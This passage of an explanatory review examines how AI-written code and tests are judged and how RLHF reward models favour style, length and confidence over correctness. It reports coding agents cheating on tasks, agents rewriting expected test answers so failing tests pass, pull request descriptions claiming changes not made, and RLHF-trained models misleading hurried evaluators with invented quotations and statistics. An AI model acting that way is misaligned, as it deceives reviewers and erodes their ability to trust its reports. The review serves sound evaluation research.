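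### Coverage and planted faults

Programmers have two common ways to measure how thorough a set of tests is. *TAM-Eval* (2026) gives the usual formula for line coverage:

line coverage = lines that the tests run ÷ lines that could run × 100

Coverage is a limited measure because a test can run a line without checking what it does. A test could calculate the fine for both library books and require only that each answer be a number. It would run the whole function, giving 100% coverage, but accept any number as the fine.

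Mutation testing checks whether tests detect mistakes. A tool plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and the mutation score is the percentage that the tests catch. In the library's function, one fault might lengthen the grace period from three days to four. The fine for the book five days late would drop to 20 cents, so the test that requires 40 would fail and so catch the fault. Another fault might remove the "max", so that a book two days late costs minus 20 cents, and the other test would catch that. The agent's tests would therefore score 100% on these two faults, while the test that accepts any number would score zero.

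Mutation testing can find weaknesses that coverage misses. *RM -RF* (2026) describes a project at Meta in which AI wrote tests to catch faults planted in thousands of pieces of Android code. Engineers accepted more than 70% of the tests. Many of the accepted tests ran no new lines of code but caught considerably more planted faults.

Neither measure would reveal the library's problem, though. The agent's two tests get perfect scores on both, yet the function undercharges by 60 cents for a book five days late. Mutation testing treats the existing code as correct and any departure from it as a fault. If the tool happened to introduce the rule the library wanted, the tests would fail, and the tool would count that as a detected fault.

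Zhao and colleagues tested how far coverage and mutation scores can be trusted. They had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each with a faulty version and a repaired one. A test counted as finding the bug if it passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one. When the models worked from repaired code, the scores gave some indication of which models wrote better tests, but were poor at separating good and bad suites by the same model.

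When the models worked from faulty code, coverage was no longer a reliable guide. Zhao and colleagues couldn't use mutation testing there, because it requires tests that pass on the existing code, and a test that exposes the bug has to fail. A maintainer with a new pull request doesn't know whether the code is faulty, so high scores on the author's own tests are weak evidence that it has no bugs. The scores are more useful for judging whether the tests will catch somebody else's mistakes later.

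The number of tests was an even poorer guide. Earlier research on human-written tests had found that larger suites caught many more planted faults. In the AI-written suites, however, the correlation between the number of tests and the mutation score was only about 0.03 across all models pooled.

### What AI-written tests leave out

In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for particular gaps in tests instead of giving each suite a single score. They had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, write tests for 895 complicated Java functions. Each model worked under four sets of instructions, which produced 14,320 tests.

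Of these, 19.7% failed. Some didn't compile, and others required an answer that the function didn't give. This is probably the least worrying result for reviewers, because a coding agent can run its tests and repair the failures before anyone sees them. Michels and colleagues point out that this has largely solved the problem of tests that don't compile. But it could make shared errors more common if an agent gets a failing test to pass by changing the required answer to match the code.

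When the models' tests ran, they covered obvious cases well. For functions that took a true-or-false input, the tests covered more than 93% of the values that mattered. They covered unusual inputs much less often, including a missing value in 34.8% of relevant cases, an empty value in 38.8% and a negative number in 23.8%.

The tests also did little to check what happens when something goes wrong. Shi and colleagues planted faults in different parts of the functions and scored the tests from 0 to 1 on how well they detected them. The average was 0.10 for error-handling code and 0.31 for fallback code, which runs when none of the expected options applies. The same gaps appeared in a separate set of 700 simple functions, but were smaller.

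Human testers have long had the same preference for normal inputs. This preference makes a passing suite weakest as evidence about rare inputs and error handling, where a careless author is most likely to have missed a flaw and a malicious one has the most room to hide one. Newer models may cover more of these cases, but they would still have to know the right behaviour in each. Shi and colleagues couldn't test for that knowledge because they treated every function as correct.

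### How often agents include tests

*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examines about 33,600 pull requests that five coding agents opened in popular projects, taken from the AIDev collection. The share that added or changed a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. Before coding agents existed, Tsay and colleagues found tests in only 15% of pull requests, although they used a narrower method to detect them.

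Most of the rise came from OpenAI's Codex, which opened more than two-thirds of July's pull requests. The share of its pull requests that included tests had risen from 31% in May to 58%. For Devin, another coding agent, the share stayed at around a third for most of the period. The merge rates in the table cover all closed pull requests in the sample.

| Agent | Pull requests with tests, July 2025 | Merged, with tests | Merged, without tests |
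|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 58% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| Claude Code | 55% | 72.1% | 70.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 44% | 56.8% | 53.8% |
| Devin | 34% | 44.1% | 60.6% |
| Cursor | 23% | 71.6% | 75.6% |

Apart from Devin's, pull requests with tests did about as well as those without. But those with tests were also much larger. The typical Claude Code pull request changed 1,736 lines if it included tests and 183 if it didn't. Maintainers have always been more reluctant to accept large changes, so they may still give credit for tests even though this comparison doesn't show it. Haque and colleagues did not adjust for size or other features, whereas Tsay and colleagues did and found a modest benefit from tests.

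They also measured only whether a test file was present, not how good it was. One hint about quality is how often somebody revised the tests after the pull request was opened. Among Devin's pull requests that included tests from the start, 59% later had changes to those tests, compared with 4% of Codex's. But few later changes could mean that the tests were good, or that nobody looked at them closely.

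### Changes that pass the tests but wouldn't be merged

An experiment published in March 2026 directly compared test results with maintainers' judgement. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects with automated tests that check whether a fix works. The agents hadn't written these tests, so they couldn't have built their own misreading of a problem into them. People had also screened the tests to remove any that would reject valid fixes.

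Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 pull requests, written by five AI models, for 95 of the problems. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests had been passed by 265 of the pull requests. The other 31 had failed, and were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each pull request. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason.

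Maintainers can be inconsistent, so they also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had really merged. They accepted only 68% of them. The researchers used this as the standard for the AI changes:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI changes accepted ÷ 0.68

For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted figure would be 50%. Even with this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests alone, and the gap was 35 points without the adjustment.

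Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem, and some fixed it but broke other code. The tests had missed these faults. Other changes worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards, which tests of behaviour aren't designed to detect. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes failed to do what was needed. Later Claude models improved mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was noticeably worse than theirs.

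Several features of the experiment affect the size of the gap. The agents got one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a first review. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would raise the 68% and make the AI changes look worse by comparison. On the other hand, they ignored missing tests, which they might normally have asked for. They couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, but they knew the changes had passed a set of tests.

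The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Whether the gap has narrowed is less certain. Maintainers' acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference was only about 4 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

Tests can also reject acceptable fixes. This was rare in this sample, as the maintainers found an acceptable fix among the failures for only one of the 27 problems they checked. But Michels and colleagues report that OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, and found serious defects in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of them. They also cite an audit of 30 leading agents in which weak tests had accepted wrong solutions for about one in five "solved"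 problems.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

Documentation has a disadvantage compared with tests because nobody can run it. Michels and colleagues describe one study in which AI-written comments on Java code were rated at least as good as the original developers' in 86.5% of cases. In another study they describe, about a fifth of the comments from early models contained inaccurate statements, which the standard automatic measures of text quality failed to detect. The studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but together they show that a comment can read well and still be wrong.

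Reviewers depend on a pull request's description more than on any other piece of documentation, because they use it to decide what to look for in the code. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They scored each description on whether its length suited the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions, or 1.7%, were seriously inconsistent with the code.

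The true rate is probably somewhat higher. When Gong and colleagues checked 600 pull requests by hand, they found that their method had caught only 55% of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. The method is also better suited to catching crude mismatches than subtle ones, since a description that mentions the right files but gets the logic backwards could score well.

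Gong and colleagues sorted 432 fully or partly inconsistent descriptions into eight types. The most common, at 45.4%, claimed changes that the code didn't contain. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or boilerplate. Omissions matter most to someone worried about intent, because a reviewer has no reason to look for a change that the description doesn't mention.

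Projects merged only 28.3% of the pull requests with seriously inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others. The inconsistent ones they did merge took an average of 55.8 hours, compared with 16.0 for the others. Much of the difference in acceptance comes from GitHub Copilot, which makes it weaker evidence that reviewers notice bad descriptions and lose confidence in the work. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and projects merged only 3.4% of those. Haque and colleagues found that Copilot usually opens a pull request before it has changed any files, so many of its mismatches may be attempts abandoned before the promised work was done. Without Copilot, projects merged about 62% of the inconsistent pull requests and 82% of the rest. Gong and colleagues still found an association after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, though they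 can't show that the descriptions caused the rejections.

A description can match the code and still be wrong about what the user wanted. The library's agent might have accurately written that its function "charges 20 cents for each day after the third". The code, the tests and the description would then all agree, but only because they came from the same reading of the rule. Together they would give a reviewer one reason to trust the change, though it might feel like three. The description might still be the most useful of them, since a librarian who can't read code could see at once that it was wrong.

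### Good results from agents that cheat

The library's agent was at least trying to do what the library had asked. An agent can also get a good-looking result without properly doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in how someone checks the work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

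Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest.

Small differences between models may be due to chance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each scenario variant ran only five times and that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but a different choice of scenarios could have given quite different rates. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for its public ones itself.

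For a reviewer, the important figure is the share of apparent successes that came from cheating, which can be higher than the share of all runs that involved cheating. Suppose an agent cheats in 8% of runs and always appears to succeed when it does, while its honest attempts succeed 60% of the time. Of 100 runs, eight would look successful because of cheating and about 55 because the agent had done the work, so roughly one in eight apparent successes would be false. Under the same assumptions, nearly three-quarters would be false at a cheating rate of 62.8%, and about one in 75 at a rate of 0.8%.

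The 60% figure is invented, and a careful reviewer would catch some of the cheating. But the passing result would look the same from all three agents, so a reviewer who knew which agent had done the work could better judge how far to trust it.

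## Reward models that score style as quality

Much of what people ask of a language model, such as advice or an explanation, has no tests to pass. For this kind of work, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on people's choices between answers, then train the language model on the reward model's scores. The reward model picks up people's habits in comparing answers and applies them to far more answers than anyone could read. If people tended to choose polished answers, for good reasons or bad, the language model may learn to polish all its answers.

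### Learning from people's choices

Each training example consists of a question and two answers, one of which somebody preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons, turns the two scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

The predicted probability that a person will prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made.

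Truth and usefulness don't appear in the formula. Any feature that helps to predict people's choices acquires weight, whatever the reason it helps. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset behind many of the best open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. If the answers in those pairs were otherwise alike, the best-fitting bonus for structure would be

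ln(65.5 / 34.5) ≈ 0.64 points.

The structured and unstructured answers probably differed in more than format. People may have chosen the structured answers because they were more complete, and complete answers often need lists. The recorded choices can't show whether people preferred completeness or the lists themselves unless they include enough thorough answers without lists and thin answers with them. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that many scoring rules can fit the same choices, and that collecting more of the same data doesn't reveal which is right.

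Even a small bonus can have a large effect, because developers usually use the scores to rank answers. If two answers have the same content, a bonus of 0.64 always puts the one with the list first, although only about two-thirds of people chose it.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Contributors who add tests to please maintainers are one example, but RLHF is a stronger one because training directly favours whatever raises the score.

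Cover letters on Freelancer.com became less informative because AI made good ones easy to write, without anyone having to work out exactly what employers were looking for. In RLHF, by contrast, polish can increase even if it remains as hard to produce as before. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and a developer keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N selection. The model hasn't changed and no answer has become easier to write, but the chosen answer is more likely than a typical one to have a confident tone or a neat list, because those features raised its score. RLHF goes further by changing the model so that it writes more answers like the chosen ones.

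Polish tends to become uninformative as it gets easier to produce, but selecting answers with a reward model that scores style can make polish a bad sign. If two answers have the same high score, the more polished one got less of that score from its content.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, observed this kind of selection when they trained two small language models on an existing reward model's scores. The average answer from one of them, Qwen3-4B, grew from 274 words to 331. Ratings by an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rose from 0.53 to 0.74 for unnecessary verbosity, but only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10 for quality. When the researchers instead trained Qwen3-4B on an edited reward model that gave less weight to style, the average answer was 285 words and scored 4.53 for quality. The second language model also became wordier when trained on the original scores, though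 its quality improved slightly more than Qwen3-4B's. The judge was itself a language model and may have had biases, but these would not affect the word counts.

### Changing one feature at a time

A long answer is often well organised and thorough too, so you can't tell from a high score what the reward model was responding to. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They studied length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis".

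The language model that did the rewriting might also have made accidental changes, such as correcting a clumsy phrase. To allow for this, the researchers had it rewrite the exaggerated answer again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions, which should both carry the same accidental changes.

For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority decided which answer was better. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models used as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

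Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed in more than 50% of cases, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated weakly with lower approval from people (−0.12) but more strongly with higher scores from a strong reward model (+0.36).

In the training comparisons where just one answer had jargon, people chose that answer only 54.4% of the time. By the same calculation as for lists, that tendency is worth a bonus of 0.18 points. A bonus that small would rarely change the result when the answers differ greatly in quality, but it could decide most comparisons between answers with the same content. This may be how a weak pattern in the data became a strong preference in the reward models.

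The reward models' preferences were close to people's on structure and sycophancy. They chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs; people chose it about as often, and the two choices differed in only about 15% of cases. The reward models also chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time, while the general-purpose models chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

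With only 100 pairs per feature, the figures for individual features are fairly rough. The questions were short, in English and without follow-up. The vagueness questions were mostly about research on language technology, where readers have particular reason to want specifics.

### When the better answer looks worse

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of style outweighing a factual error in the scores of a reward model called FsfairX. The question is why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer correctly explains in two plain sentences that the green pigment fades and others become visible. The other is longer, uses bold text and includes an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the true one at −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead amounts to only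 a 50.4% chance that people would prefer the false answer, but a system that keeps the top-scoring answer would still choose it.

RM-Bench, a test for reward models, contains many cases in which the worse answer is the more stylish one. These are its hard cases. In its easy cases, the better answer is also the more stylish one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the better answer scored higher in Shinoda and colleagues' tests. Guessing would give 50%. INF is a reward model about ten times the size of FsfairX.

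| Reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 92.8% | 52.4% | 75.0% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

INF was the top reward model on a widely used general test, but it did little better than guessing when style favoured the worse answer. Its success on the easy cases therefore depends partly on style, which a developer who looked only at the overall score would not see.

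More recent results are no better. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that five open reward models averaged 52.5% on RM-Bench's hard cases. On another test, built from people's votes between chatbot answers in cases where style conflicted with the vote, the models averaged 32.8%, which is worse than guessing. Both tests use cases chosen because style is misleading, so the models would make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. All five were also fairly small, and the ones that leading developers use internally may be better.

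### Reward models that penalise length too much

Developers have known for years that reward models prefer long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a longer answer can still be correct. Each problem had three answers: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a padded correct one (477).

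Padding a correct answer should not change how often an unbiased reward model scores it above a wrong one. An older reward model favored the correct answer more often when it was padded, which is the familiar bias. Several newer models, including some of the best available, favored it less often when it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and as a result a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one.

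The same reward models were also biased against expressions of doubt. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, every model favoured those that expressed no doubt, although a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning.

The last row of the RM-Bench table shows a similar overcorrection. The method, by Zeyu Huang and others, estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that estimate from the scores. With this correction, FsfairX improved by 30 points on the hard cases and got 29 points worse on the easy ones, so its overall accuracy did not change.

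Lamparth and colleagues applied the same method to five reward models and found that the usual check, the correlation between length and score across all answers, can miss a length bias. In one test, the average strength of that correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But some questions call for longer answers than others, so the correlation across all questions can vanish while a bias remains within each one. Among answers to the same question, the four leading reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before the correction. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction. The bias within a question is the one that matters, because training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same question.

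### Ways to remove a bias

The simplest approach is to subtract a penalty for length, and another is to retrain the reward model on examples that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a particular feature, added it to the answer people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep ranking that answer lower. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the reward models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did.

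Other methods edit the reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues represented its internal activity for an answer as a list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists over verbose answers and over concise ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to get a direction, *p*, that stands for length. They then removed the part of each answer's activity that lay along it:

edited activity = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*

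This reduced the biases related to length, expressions of doubt and answer order, without noticeably lowering accuracy on a general test. It didn't work well for sycophancy or for bias toward the style of particular language models, which don't seem to correspond to a single direction.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted and one in plain text. They then used a tool that splits a reward model's internal activity into simpler components to find which ones responded to the formatting. Most were in the early layers, which process surface features of the text. Switching off ten of these components improved accuracy on RM-Bench's hard cases by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

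Shinoda and colleagues held fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons at their typical values. This avoided the heavy losses on easy cases that came with the length corrections, but it hardly changed results on hard cases, where one reward model gained about two points and FsfairX lost nearly one.

Liu and colleagues' method estimates which features most influence the scores on a new set of answers and corrects for several at once. It raised the reward models' average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's hard cases, and from 32.8% to 50.8%, about the level of guessing, on the test based on people's votes.

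### Removing one bias can expose another

These methods make a reward model less sensitive to features that somebody has thought to name. That may not be enough, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a reward model computes

score = quality + 0.8 × length + 0.6 × confidence

and has to choose among three answers. Only quality matters to the user.

| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Original score | Score without length |
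|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | **3.4** | **2.6** |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | **4.4** | **1.2** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 5 | **3.8** | **3.0** |

Suppose a reward model ranks answers A, B and C. A is the best, but B ranks first because it is long. The developer notices this and removes length from the score. B then drops to last place, and C ranks first because it sounds confident. The user gets an answer of zero quality both before and after the fix, but the developer can truthfully report that the length bias is gone.

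The reward model's weight on confidence was 0.6 both before and after the repair. C already outscored A before the repair, and only B's length had kept C from ranking first. If confidence had been removed instead of length, B would have beaten A by 3.2 to 2.8. A ranks first only when both are removed.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. It is especially likely with length and confidence, because expressing doubt takes extra words. A penalty on length therefore discourages caveats, which reward models already tend to score lower.

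### An experiment with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, on the scores of a leading open reward model, minus a penalty:

training score = reward model's score − *λ* × (length in tokens / 100)

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The researchers set *λ* to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each setting.

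| Average result | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean confidence was uninformative. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model's confidence rose, its accuracy fell, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the damage. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty was the cause.

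It is less certain that confidence replaced length in the way the example suggests. Accuracy fell by 15 points while expressed confidence rose by only 0.04. Shorter answers might have left the model less room to recall and check facts, in which case part of the harm came from penalising useful length. The experiment also used only one small language model and one reward model. That reward model's developers had already tried to remove a preference for length from its training data, so a further penalty may have been unusually harmful.

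The length penalty didn't affect every feature connected with length. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although the penalty might have encouraged it by favoring shorter answers. In a separate analysis, Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

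### Why a fixed test set can't tell repair from relocation

Developers usually evaluate a reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Suppose two developers use the reward model from the example, remove length from its score and keep the highest-scoring of many answers. The first developer's language model writes answers like A and B but never like C, so A wins and the repair works. The second developer's model writes all three kinds, so C wins. A fixed test set gives both developers identical results, because the reward model and the test answers are the same. Adding answers like C to the test would show that the reward model still overrates them, but not whether a particular language model will produce them.

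Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their simplified setting, the score is quality plus length plus confidence, each with a weight of 1, and the repair removes length. All three features follow bell curves. A number *β* sets how strongly training holds the language model to its original behaviour. The repair changes the average answer after training by

change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / *β*

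change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / *β*

Both correlations describe the language model's answers before training. Rewarding length also encourages whatever tends to accompany it. If the model's longer answers tend to be better, for example, removing that reward lowers quality. The table shows four language models with *β* set to 1.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
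|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the test set are the same in every row, so any score computed from the test set is also the same. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every test answer. Adding more questions or features to the test doesn't help, because the outcomes differ only in what each language model tends to write.

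In the paper's own version of the two middle rows, length and confidence are positively correlated, so confidence falls instead of rising. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in an unwanted feature as substitution, even a welcome one. This makes their category broader than its name suggests, though the proof holds for changes in either direction.

The theorem shows that a fixed test set can fail to distinguish these outcomes, not that it always will. If the test answers come from the language model that the developer is about to train, and *β* is known, the developer can estimate the result by giving more weight to the answers that training would favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the model rarely wrote before.

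Many tests also miss changes in the size of the scores, because they record only which answer scored higher. If a repair halves every score, the rankings stay the same, but training pushes the model less strongly, as if *β* had doubled.

Shinoda and colleagues found that a reward model's test accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it trains language models. Of the reward models they tested, INF had the highest overall accuracy on both tests. Yet language models trained on its choices often did worse than those trained on the choices of much smaller reward models with a bias correction.

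### What it would take to show that a repair worked

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing these biases, and none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without side effects. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the result came from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-testing. Another 12 found that language models' output improved under the corrected scores, but didn't track other unwanted features properly. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of that output. None of the 30 checked whether language models had become more confident.

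The methods may work even where evidence is missing. When Lamparth and colleagues re-tested Fein and colleagues' method, it still improved results for four of the five reward models.

They also prove that a different kind of evaluation is sufficient. The developer trains the language model twice, once with the original reward model and once with the repaired one, and compares the two resulting models' answers on true quality and on the average level of every other unwanted feature. These measurements identify which of the four outcomes has occurred, because the outcomes are defined by exactly those quantities.

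The evaluation is harder to carry out than to prove correct. Best-of-N selection or a short training run can replace full training, but Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with at least two unrelated language models because the result depends on the starting model. Averages can also hide a change that makes some answers more confident and others less so.

A bigger difficulty is that developers have no practical and reliable way to measure the true quality of most kinds of answer, which is why they use reward models. They can check responses to factual questions against known answers, as in the length-penalty experiment, but advice and explanations need a separate judge, who may also be swayed by style.

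The result also covers only the features the developer thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. A language model could pass on all three and still exploit a bias nobody had listed, like the model Anthropic trained to put chocolate in recipes.

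## Whether training for human approval makes errors harder to see

When training exploits a quirk that only the reward model has, a developer can discover the problem by reading some of the answers. For example, most people would reject a savoury recipe with chocolate in it, even if the reward model scored it highly. If training instead produces wrong answers that people also find convincing, reading more of them may not reveal the errors.

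### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards for an answer. The true reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The human reward depends on whether people, usually in a hurry, approve of it. The training reward is an automated estimate of human approval, such as a reward model's score.

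RLHF raises the training reward. Since a reward model probably shares some of people's weaknesses, this could also raise human approval without raising correctness.

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and people approve 40 of its right answers and 20 of its wrong ones. After training, it still gets 50 right, and people still approve 40 of those, but they now approve 30 of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers that people accept has risen from 40% to 60%. Anyone who measures only approval would see progress, because overall approval has risen from 60% to 70%.

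### An experiment with hurried evaluators

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) looked for this pattern in two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read passages of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

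For the questions, they trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general votes between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing a problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly written two or three simple tests. This crude reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

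They then recruited 35 people on the freelance site Upwork to judge the arguments and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for an argument, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for a program, which they could run. They didn't know whether the work came from before or after training.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
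|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, at least for programs, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them.

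When Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness instead, accuracy rose and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to come from training on an imitation of human approval, not from reinforcement learning in general.

They call the effect "unintended" sophistry, meaning that the developers didn't intend it. The model needn't have intended it either.

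### Persuasive programs that were harder to read

After training, the incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer of the helper functions that make code easier to follow, which suggests that good style didn't win the evaluators over. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code relied on a few tests of their own, and training had favoured programs that pass simple tests.

In one example, the program the model wrote before training passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but its clear structure let evaluators find the mistake easily. The program it wrote after training passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

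The arguments about passages, by contrast, became more consistent and supported wrong answers with better-chosen or invented quotations. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of economic statistics the model had made up.

Persuasiveness and polish are different properties, because what persuades a reviewer depends on how they check the work. A fluent argument can mislead a reviewer who reads for coherence, while someone who runs a few easy tests can be misled by ugly code that passes them, and distrusting polish would not prevent that.

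### Missing passages and a reversed result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. The reward models scored each argument from the question, the two answers and the argument itself, without the passage, so they could reward plausibility but could not identify the correct answer.

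The code cut off each passage after 482 tokens, so the language model received only the start. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Training on these passages can teach a model to sound right, but not to answer correctly very often. When the researchers reran the original code, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

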